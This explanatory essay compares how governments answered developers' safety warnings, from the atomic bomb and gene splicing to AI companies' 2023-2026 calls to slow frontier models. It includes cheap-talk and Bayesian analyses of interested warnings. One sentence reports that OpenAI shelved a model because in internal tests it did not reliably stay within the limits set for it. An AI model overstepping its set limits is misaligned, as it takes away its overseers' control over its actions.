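# How governments have responded to technology developers' safety warnings

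## Developers' warnings and the ways governments answer them

Governments have responded in very different ways when the people who build a technology warn that it is dangerous. In 1939 physicists warned the US government that an atomic bomb was possible, and the government built one. In 1974 biologists warned that gene splicing, the joining of DNA from different organisms, could produce dangerous microbes, and the government wrote laboratory rules. The responses differed partly because the physicists feared that Germany would have the weapon first, which gave officials a reason to hurry, while the biologists feared their own experiments.

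Since 2023 the heads of AI companies have issued similar warnings about products they sell. To compare these cases, we use "developer" to mean the scientists or company that create a technology, as distinct from outside experts who study it. A "safety warning" is a statement to officials or the public that a technology could cause serious harm unless somebody acts.

### Who gives the warning

Scientists who made a discovery tend to warn early, before anyone has a product to sell, but they still have something to lose, such as credit for their results. In the spring of 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and those who wanted that credit refused, according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, a historical essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Szilard was asking for a moratorium, an agreed or imposed temporary halt to a kind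 of work.

A company that warns about a technology it sells earns money from that technology and, like its competitors, would have to follow any rule it asks for. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" (quoted in Leach, 2026, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*). Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, went further in September 2026 and called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei concedes that critics accuse his company of hype and of regulatory capture, in which an industry, or part of it, shapes rules for its own benefit.

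Employees who speak against their employer often know things the company has not disclosed. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, disclosed internal company research. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says this research linked the company's Instagram service to harm to teenagers' mental health, while the company publicly denied the evidence. When employees face reprisals, the first usually comes from their employer, before any official has responded. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, co-wrote a paper on the harms of very large language models, and Leach writes that Google then ousted her. Google said it had accepted her resignation.

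Warnings from outside experts differ from those given by developers. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, who neither made nor sold chlorofluorocarbons, argued that these chemicals would damage the ozone layer. The manufacturers disputed their findings for years. Officials who receive a warning of this kind hear from both the experts and the industry. When a developer gives the warning, it comes from the party that would usually dispute it, and officials have to work out why.

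In AI, the line between developers and outsiders is blurred. Yoshua Bengio, who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, is a university researcher, but he also did some of the research on which today's systems rest. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* notes that some of the experts who warn of catastrophe work, or used to work, at the companies building the systems.

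### Why officials depend on developers

For a time, almost all knowledge of a new technology comes from the people building it. During the Second World War, some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody could settle the question by experiment, because igniting the atmosphere would have killed everyone, so the answer depended on the physicists' calculations. One of them later complained that the worry had got into a document in Washington, and that every so often someone there would notice it and send the question back down to the people whose work had raised it.

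Leach studied six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. She counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants but also says that 21 people testified, so the exact share is uncertain. The senators' use of the testimony is more telling. Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not yet do so. In a later hearing the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among the technology's productive uses without that qualification. He also said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen", although two of the witnesses had signed the letter asking for one. Leach reads this as industry influence. However, a senator might have reached the same view of a pause by looking at the competition between companies, and the hearing transcripts alone are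 not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Governments can also draw on the knowledge of people other than a technology's developers. In the 1920s a federal court refused to admit the result of a lie-detector test because the method lacked general acceptance among scientists. This standard let the judges rely on people with no stake in the machine. That works where independent scientists can examine the technology. It is harder with a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) because the company controls access to the model and holds much of the evidence about how it behaves.

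One remedy is pre-release testing, in which a government or outside body examines a model before the public can use it. In the United States, this is the job of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for better evidence could make officials less dependent on developers, but it also makes a technology harder to control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In its early stages a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Factories, jobs and habits have grown up around the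 technology by then, and each is a reason to leave it alone. Legal scholars describe a related difficulty, the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The paper applies both ideas to AI.

The lie detector, or polygraph, is an example of the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology becomes hard to control once it is widely used. John Larson, a police officer and physiology student in California, first used his machine on a real crime in 1921. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that by 1983 American employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year to screen people for jobs. It also found little scientific evidence that the tests were valid. Congress barred most private employers from the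 practice in 1988. Ignorance doesn't fully explain the delay, because judges had already rejected the machine in the 1920s. Collingridge's argument explains why late control is hard, but not why officials who already have doubts fail to act on them.

Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as hopeless, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also points out. Since nobody can foresee every harm, he advised governments to favour technologies whose mistakes people can notice and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling list his suggestions, which include keeping several technical options open, making a system's performance less sensitive to error and reducing experts' dogmatism. For instance, a system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units that need specialised and expensive infrastructure.

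A developer's warning gives officials some information about a technology while it is still easy to control. The first evidence of nuclear fission came in December 1938, and physicists warned President Roosevelt by letter in August 1939, more than three years before anyone had achieved a sustained chain reaction. But a warning that early rests largely on theory, and officials can seldom check it without the help of the people who gave it.

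### Seven responses

Government responses to safety warnings fall into seven kinds.

- Inaction: officials leave the technology alone, because they reject the warning, cannot agree on an answer or want more evidence.
- Conditions on funding: a public body pays for research only if the researchers follow safety rules. The rules do not reach anyone who works with private money.
- Binding safety law: a legislature sets requirements for everyone in the field, with penalties for breaking them.
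- Ownership: the state runs the technology itself. Nationalisation is the transfer of an industry or its key assets to government ownership or control.
- Secrecy or export control: the state restricts who may know about the technology or receive it. An export control is a legal limit on sending a product or knowledge abroad or giving it to foreign nationals.
- Voluntary agreement: companies make promises to the government. A voluntary commitment is a public promise of this kind that no law enforces.
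- Penalties on the warner: officials investigate, exclude or otherwise punish the person or company that raised the alarm.

American presidents have two other tools that can serve several of these purposes. An executive order is a written instruction to federal agencies that a later president can revoke. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety in January 2025. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

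A government can combine several responses in one case. In the few years after the Second World War, American nuclear scientists faced state ownership, secrecy and penalties. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly over the materials for nuclear weapons and made whole categories of nuclear information secret from the moment of discovery. In the same years, the FBI and the House Committee on Un-American Activities pursued members of the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had lobbied for civilian control of nuclear work, and smeared several of them with selective leaks.

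The last of the seven responses, punishing a developer for its warning, is the hardest to identify because officials rarely admit to it. In March 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, named Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Such a designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from certain contracts. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government acted because Anthropic insisted on limits to official use of its models and spoke publicly about its concerns.

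Courts have since ruled differently on the two designations. In August a California judge called one "unlawful retaliation", as reported by Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found no connection between the order and Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, and attributed the order to the company's refusal of a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Anthropic has challenged that ruling. While the litigation continues, one of the two parties disputes the description "penalty on the warner".

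### The cases

The table gives the year or period of each warning and the main response, which in some cases came years later.

| Technology | Who warned | Year | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Engineers who investigated explosions | 1830s | Binding safety law |
| Aircraft | Aircraft makers and operators | 1920s | Binding safety law |
| Atomic bomb | Physicists in the field | 1939 | Government weapons programme, then ownership and secrecy |
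| Hydrogen bomb | Scientists advising the government | 1949 | Government went ahead; later a penalty on a leading adviser |
| Gene splicing | Biologists in the field | 1974 | Conditions on funding |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Outside chemists | 1974 | Binding safety law |
| Cryptography | Government officials, about researchers' publications | Late 1970s | Secrecy and export control |
| Radio messages to extraterrestrials | Members of the research community | 2006 | Inaction |
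| AI models | Company heads | 2023 | Voluntary agreement |
| AI models | Former company insiders | 2024 | Inaction in Congress |
| AI models in military use | Anthropic | 2026 | Supply-chain risk designation; whether it was a penalty is in dispute |
| Frontier models | Company heads | 2026 | Voluntary agreement; bills stalled in Congress |

Most of these cases are included because someone directly involved in the technology raised the alarm and the official response is on record. Three others are there for comparison. Outside chemists gave the first warning about the ozone layer, the engineers who studied boiler explosions were more investigators than builders, and in cryptography the government was alarmed by what researchers were publishing. The case in the final row is the least settled. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the sequel to his September essay, Amodei (2026) asks for binding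 law in addition to a White House accord with the industry. When he published it on 30 November, American AI legislation had "largely stalled" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), and control of Congress was due to change hands in January.

Famous cases are over-represented, here and in the literature. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which Vermeer says he chose primarily because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. AI Impacts searched for scientists who had considered whether their own research might cause a global catastrophe and found five examples, one of which was AI. Historians are least likely to hear of mistaken warnings that officials ignored,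 since nothing happened afterwards to make anyone write about them. The table can therefore illustrate how each response works, but counting its rows would be a poor way to estimate how often governments choose each one.

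## How officials judge warnings from people with a stake in the technology

An official who receives a safety warning from a developer has to judge the developer as well as the technology. The developer usually knows more about the danger than anyone in government, but it may also gain from the rules it asks for, for instance if it is a large company that can easily afford to comply and its smaller competitors can't. Officials would lose most of the available information about a new technology if they ignored every interested party, but believing every warning would let companies decide what the rules are.

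### A model of advice from an interested party

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, one party knows a fact and sends a message about it to another, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Sending the message does not itself leave the sender worse off, the receiver cannot check it, and the two parties prefer somewhat different decisions. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

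Suppose the danger of a technology lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An official wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, so a danger of 0.4 calls for a strictness of 0.4. A developer knows the danger and wants rules that are stricter by 0.1, because strict rules keep competitors out. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual rules and the ones it prefers. If the official believed the developer's figures, the developer would overstate the danger by 0.1. The official would learn to subtract 0.1, the developer would add more, and exact figures would soon be uninformative.

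This developer can still credibly tell the official whether the danger is above or below 0.3, but nothing more precise. The official answers "low" with a strictness of 0.15 and "high" with 0.65, the middles of the two ranges. If the danger is exactly 0.3, the developer would like a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both answers. It prefers 0.15 when the danger is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie. A developer that wants rules only 0.01 stricter than the official does can credibly distinguish as many as seven ranges. When the gap is 0.25 or more, the official learns nothing from the developer's messages.

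The direction of the bias also matters. On a scale of danger from 0 to 1, a developer that wants rules 0.1 looser than the official does can credibly tell the official whether a danger is above or below 0.7, so a warning of "high" danger is stronger evidence when it comes from a company that dislikes regulation. Crawford and Sobel assume that the receiver knows the size and direction of the sender's bias, but officials have to guess both, and much of the argument about AI companies' warnings is about what those companies' biases are.

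### How far a warning should move an official

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can be used to calculate how much a warning should raise an official's estimate of danger. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, so the chance of danger before any warning is 10%. Developers warn about 90 of the dangerous technologies and 270 (30%) of the 900 harmless ones. The official hears 360 warnings, of which 90 are right, so a warning raises the estimate to 25%.

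Now suppose that a developer loses something by giving a warning, such as sales or time, and that false warnings drop to 45, or 5% of the harmless technologies. The official then hears 135 warnings, of which 90 are correct, so the chance that a technology is dangerous, given a warning, is about 67%.

| Chance of a warning if dangerous | Chance of a warning if harmless | Estimated danger after a warning | Estimated danger after silence |
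|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 45% | 5% | 50% | 6% |

In the bottom row, the cost also deters half of the developers who have a true warning to give. Warnings are then less informative than in the row above, and 55 of the 100 dangerous technologies go unreported. A cost therefore helps the official only if it deters false warnings much more than true ones.

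Even the 25% estimate may be enough for an official to act on without being convinced that the developer is right. If a safety rule costs less than a quarter of the harm it would prevent, it is worth having on average, although three in four warnings are false.

A second developer's warning can also help officials judge the danger. If two companies assess a technology independently, and each warns about 30% of harmless technologies, a warning from both raises the estimated probability of danger to 50%. If they share a commercial reason to warn, the second warning adds little. The distinction mattered on 30 November 2026, when Amodei published the sequel to his essay on slowing AI and, hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blogger describes the warnings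 as "a chorus", while granting that some will see a consensus.

### The charge of regulatory capture

The best-known accusation came in October 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that hurt start-ups.

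Critics often borrow an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who published *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983 after working on regulation in the US government. His example was laws banning Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because legal shops were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason for the law, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping it. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in 2023, describing company heads who asked for regulation as the bootleggers. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so officials have to allow for his interest as well.

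By late 2026 critics could point to competition from cheap Chinese open-weight models as a more specific motive. Customers can download, modify and run these models on their own machines. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that they trailed the leading closed American models by little more than four months. Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, told the site that the timing of the companies' calls to slow down was "very suspicious", although she also believes their safety concerns are real. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Anthropic and OpenAI have also backed bills to tighten limits on chip technology for China, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, and those limits would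 hamper some of the same competitors.

The companies usually reply that they are asking for rules that would bind themselves. In his 2025 answer to Sacks, Amodei pointed out that the California law his company had endorsed exempted smaller developers. The law he now proposes would likewise apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The Tech Trenches blogger answers that a company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs of testing and waiting with a fraction of the money. That objection is a good reason to look closely at who pays for a proposed rule, but it doesn't settle whether the danger exists, just as the bootleggers' profits in Yandle's example don't settle whether the Baptists were right about alcohol.

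An official can also compare what a company requests with what its warning implies. A company that fears its own models should want outsiders to have the power to stop them. Experts and former government evaluators interviewed for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies were trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight. Two months later, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, a request that is harder to explain by those motives.

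### Whether delays show sincerity

Warnings are easy to make, so the companies' defenders point to what the companies have given up. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly sacrificed revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long and expensive first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

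Anthropic used the time partly to move staff to safety and security work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable have already moved, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei concedes that it will make up for some of the lost time.

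The delay is probably not good evidence of sincerity, because a company that warned only for commercial advantage might also find it worth the expense. One of the delay's main purposes was to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them has the product, so a company that cared only about profit would want to guard them too. Work on alignment, or getting a model to behave as people intend, also has commercial value, since customers don't want software that ignores instructions.

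Outsiders also cannot easily check that the delay took place. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs, and another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. The strongest evidence that the delay was real is Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, which disclosed a delay of more than a month before the essay appeared, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported. A company can face legal action over a false statement in a prospectus, which is why even the Tech Trenches blogger accepts that Anthropic moved something.

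Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but an official can learn very little from that rise about whether the delay hurt the company. Investors could already have read about the delay in the prospectus, the shares were recovering from a fall the week before, and funds that track a stock index had to buy them that day.

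OpenAI's delays are hard to interpret for a different reason. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it in internal tests. The decision presumably cost OpenAI sales, but most manufacturers would hold back a product that failed its tests, if only to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment. In 2019 OpenAI also withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released that version nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse, and critics have cited the episode as a false alarm ever since.

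The same arithmetic as before can roughly show how strongly such delays suggest sincerity. Suppose an official thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or strategic. If a sincere company would accept a six-week delay 80% of the time and a strategic one 40%, the delay raises the chance that the company is sincere from 50% to 67%. These numbers are invented too, and an official who thinks a strategic company would be just as likely to delay to protect its weights should not change their estimate.

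A larger sacrifice would be more convincing, but a sincere company might have reasons not to make one. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley, imagines a developer that thinks it has an 80% chance of building advanced AI safely and that its rivals have a 60% chance. That developer would ask everyone to slow down but refuse to stop alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi similarly reads the company's prospectus as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. A strategic company would behave the same way, so a refusal to stop alone doesn't help an official distinguish a sincere company from a strategic one.

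A company can sincerely believe its warning and still be wrong, so an official who wants to know about the danger has to look at the evidence behind it. In 2026 Anthropic let researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, examine internal data and interview staff. The researchers estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI. That supports one premise of Amodei's warning, that AI is speeding up AI research. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so officials who read the published report are still relying partly on the company.

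### How often alarms prove false

Officials would judge warnings better if they knew how often past ones were mistaken. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), the best-known collection of cases, was published by the EU's European Environment Agency and contains 14 histories of hazards such as asbestos, benzene and mad cow disease. The editors chose hazards whose effects scientists already understood fairly well. They asked each chapter's author when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did, and what their action or inaction cost. In case after case, officials had a sound warning and acted years or decades late. The editors looked for examples of the opposite mistake, costly action against a harmless technology, but included none.

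The agency returned to that gap in a second volume in 2013. In one of its chapters, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that other writers had described as false alarms. They judged only four to be genuine:

- the mass vaccination of Americans against swine flu in 1976, before an epidemic that never came
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, which caused tumours in rats by a process that does not apply to people
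- restrictions on irradiated food
- measures against a fungal disease of maize, southern corn leaf blight.

Hansen and Tickner put the remaining 84 into other groups, such as hazards that had turned out to be real and hazards on which the science was still unsettled. They concluded that regulators worry too much about false alarms.

There are several objections to this method. The 2001 editors started from hazards already known to be real and looked back for the warnings, so they were bound to find warnings that were right. Hansen and Tickner, who both favour precaution, sorted the cases in the later study, and they did not count a case as a false alarm while scientists still disagreed about it. They also left out alarms that had never led to regulation. Those cases matter a great deal to an official deciding whether to believe a warning, because mistaken warnings that were sensibly ignored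 still count towards how often warnings are wrong.

Four out of 88 also can't be taken as the rate of false alarms, because the 88 were cases that somebody had already disputed in print, and nobody knows how many warnings were issued in total over the same period. The false-warning rate in the example above, 30% or 5%, is a share of harmless technologies, and neither volume provides the data to estimate it. In many of the agency's cases the manufacturers had denied the danger, so the record offers little evidence about warnings that come from manufacturers themselves. It can still be used to check the claim that experts have raised false alarms before, since many of the supposed examples don't hold up.

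### The encryption disclosure of November 2026

A developer's warning is easier to judge when it comes with evidence that outsiders can examine. On 30 November 2026, the day of Amodei's essay, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Unreleased versions of its Claude model produced the findings. One paper described a new attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2024 and that are meant to withstand quantum computers.

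In a statement quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems and that it had tried and failed to turn the attack into a real threat. But the finding lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the efficient kind that both standards use. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

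Outside cryptographers largely agreed. Anthropic had sent drafts to several of them on 16 November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published on the day of the release by members of this new body of 21 specialists, called the scale of the attack "galactic". The attack needs far more than 2^1,000 operations on a quantum computer to break even the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks are also impractical, but they need much less computation than this one.

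The result matters because the computation needed for the new attack grows far more slowly than cryptographers had expected as a lattice's components get larger. The standards build each lattice from several components, but they keep the size of each component fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more, so they don't use the larger sizes at which the attack has its advantage. The group expected someone to improve the attack soon but could not say whether improvements would ever threaten the standards in use. It advised organisations to keep adopting the standards and to build systems in which a broken method is easy to replace.

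Members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group have their own interests, since some work for or advise technology companies, but the group lists their affiliations and states that they serve in a personal capacity. More importantly, other cryptographers can check the mathematics. Anthropic also had a record on the subject, since its Mythos model had found an attack in July on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, the model took 60 hours, and the attack in effect halved the strength of the scheme's keys. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers later withdrew it.

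However, two successes don't show how often such attempts fail. Chris Peikert, a member of the group, had asked AI companies on 20 November to report failed attacks as well as successes, and the group's assessment repeated the request. An official who hears only about successful attacks cannot tell whether the models are breaking a large or small share of encryption schemes.

Critics objected more to how the news came out than to the mathematics. On 29 November an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the group's website, and by midday the post had more than 1.9 million views and people were speculating that a major break was coming. The engineer said he had not meant it as an announcement. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, considered the research very significant but asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure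 company, called the result a "nothingburger" before he could have read it and again after it was available.

On 2 December, the US Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly judged that AI models' recent discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. The White House repeated this after a meeting with AI companies, Reuters reported. On the same day as the joint statement, the NSA called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat" and urged agencies to upgrade, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The two positions are compatible because adversaries can store encrypted data now and read it years later, and upgrades take years.

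The government's assessment covered more than Anthropic's papers, and outsiders can't check all of it. The agencies confirmed that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, but did not name the systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). They had assessed the threat with the companies involved. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed on something that was "a big deal" and could not yet give all the details, as quoted in Windows Central's *Do not ignore this. This is no longer a drill*. He advised moving to the post-quantum standards, which suggests that the undisclosed findings concern older encryption rather than lattices.

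## Scientists' pauses that became conditions of research funding

In 1974, biologists warned about gene splicing and postponed some of their own experiments, although they could not point to any accident or illness it had caused. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, made their precautions a condition of its grants. After 2011, researchers who study dangerous viruses also paused their work, and the government again responded through its grants, but these scientists disagreed much more among themselves.

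### The experiments and the fear

In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford University joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Biologists call such a combination recombinant DNA. Berg planned to put the new molecule into living *E. coli* next. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) recounts that another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected, and that Berg dropped the plan after talking to colleagues. The fear was that bacteria carrying a tumour virus's genes would escape, settle in people's intestines and spread.

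The following year Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen made such experiments far easier. They cut DNA with an enzyme, inserted a piece into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy when they divide) and let *E. coli* take up the ring. The method could combine DNA from any two organisms. Boyer described it at a conference in 1973. The audience was excited, but also worried enough to vote to send a letter to the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy asked Berg to chair a committee on the risks.

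### The Berg letter and the Asilomar conference

Berg's committee published an open letter in July 1974. Its eleven signatories asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would splice DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into plasmids or similar carriers. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting to decide what should happen next.

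Nobody could enforce this moratorium, but Grace found that all scientists observed it, even those who thought it unnecessary. It probably helped that the signatories were among the most respected people in a small field, that they were giving up experiments of their own, and that the planned meeting meant the wait would be fairly short.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most participants were biologists, but some lawyers, journalists and officials also attended. They had almost no data. Some tried to imagine what would happen if an altered gut bacterium spread around the world. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that a spliced organism would compete poorly with natural ones and soon die out. The organisers doubted until the end that the participants would agree on anything.

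The participants agreed to sort experiments by estimated risk and match each group to one of four sets of precautions. They also listed a further group of experiments that nobody should do yet. Cohen voted against the final document, as did James Watson, a discoverer of the structure of DNA who had signed the Berg letter and then changed his mind. Grace writes that the conference ended the moratorium, whereas Issues in Science and Technology describes the participants as extending it. Each account is partly right, because most experiments could resume under precautions while the most dangerous ones stayed on hold.

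### Containment levels

NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They combined physical containment, which keeps organisms inside the laboratory, with biological containment, which makes them unlikely to survive outside it.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary laboratory and careful standard practice |
| P2 | Limited access during experiments, and a safety cabinet for steps that produce a lot of airborne droplets |
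| P3 | A separate area with controlled entry and air flowing inwards, and safety cabinets for open work |
| P4 | An isolated, sealed facility with airlocks, showers, changes of clothing and treatment of all waste |
| EK1 | K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which survives poorly in the gut |
| EK2 | A strain weakened so that at most one cell in 100 million could keep the spliced DNA going outside the laboratory |
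| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose weakness tests in animals and people had confirmed |

Cloning random fragments of mouse DNA in *E. coli* required P3 and EK2. The same experiment with frog DNA required only P2 and EK2. DNA from an adult monkey or human required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, because viruses hidden in primate DNA are more likely to infect people. The guidelines banned some experiments at any containment level, such as cloning the gene for botulinum toxin.

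If the biologist with the mouse DNA spilled a millilitre of dense culture, containing about a billion bacteria, about ten of them could survive and keep the mouse DNA under the EK2 standard. A litre would leave about 10,000, so biological containment made a spill less dangerous, but a secure room was still necessary. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, bred a strain that needed a nutrient the gut does not supply, and NIH approved it in December 1976. Grace notes that the weakened bacteria later turned out to be hardier than their makers had believed.

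### What a grant condition could enforce

NIH enforced its guidelines through funding rather than law. A university that accepted NIH money agreed to follow them, a local committee checked its laboratories, and NIH could suspend or withdraw a grant if a researcher broke the rules. For most academic biologists, losing NIH support would have meant closing their laboratories.

NIH used this power sparingly. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat genes in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and had to explain themselves to a Senate subcommittee, but NIH did not withdraw their funding. Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, did lose research grants, because in 1980 he tried a treatment involving recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without his university's approval.

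Under this system, NIH couldn't punish a company that took none of its money. This gap soon mattered, because Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in the spring of 1976, before the guidelines came out. Grace reports that industry followed the guidelines voluntarily. Companies had practical reasons to do so, since they recruited from universities that already used the rules, and a careless firm risked lawsuits and harsher legislation.

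The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), extended the federal rules to everyone within its borders, including private companies. On the evening NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a public hearing on the research, and in July the city council imposed a moratorium on work at the P3 and P4 levels. It also appointed a review board made up mostly of nonscientists. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the board met twice a week through the autumn and heard scientists explain and defend their plans. In February 1977 the council let the research go ahead under an ordinance that added a city biohazards committee and regular inspections to the federal rules.

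Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. According to the essay, public participation built the trust that made this possible. Much of that growth would have happened under almost any rules, because Harvard and MIT are there. Still, the case is good evidence that strict local regulation did not drive the industry away.

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, several of which would have extended the guidelines to private laboratories. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent national commission to regulate the field. Representative Paul Rogers wanted the health department to do it, and he wanted to limit stricter local laws like the one in Cambridge. Biologists who had welcomed the guidelines lobbied hard against Kennedy's version, arguing that new evidence made the danger look much smaller. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own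 bill that September, and Congress never passed a law on the subject.

### Why NIH relaxed the rules

Some of that evidence came from specialists in gut infections, whom the organisers of Asilomar had largely left out. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, they concluded that K-12 was so poorly adapted to the gut that splicing would not turn it into an epidemic germ. Cohen also reported that bacteria could join foreign DNA to their own inside living cells, which suggested that similar recombination had long occurred in nature.

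NIH then tested the original fear. In a P4 laboratory, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin spliced the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The animals almost never became infected, although tiny amounts of the ordinary virus infected them easily. NIH's revised guidelines of December 1978 exempted some kinds of experiment and lowered the containment level for many others. Later revisions loosened the rules further, and Grace writes that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on such research.

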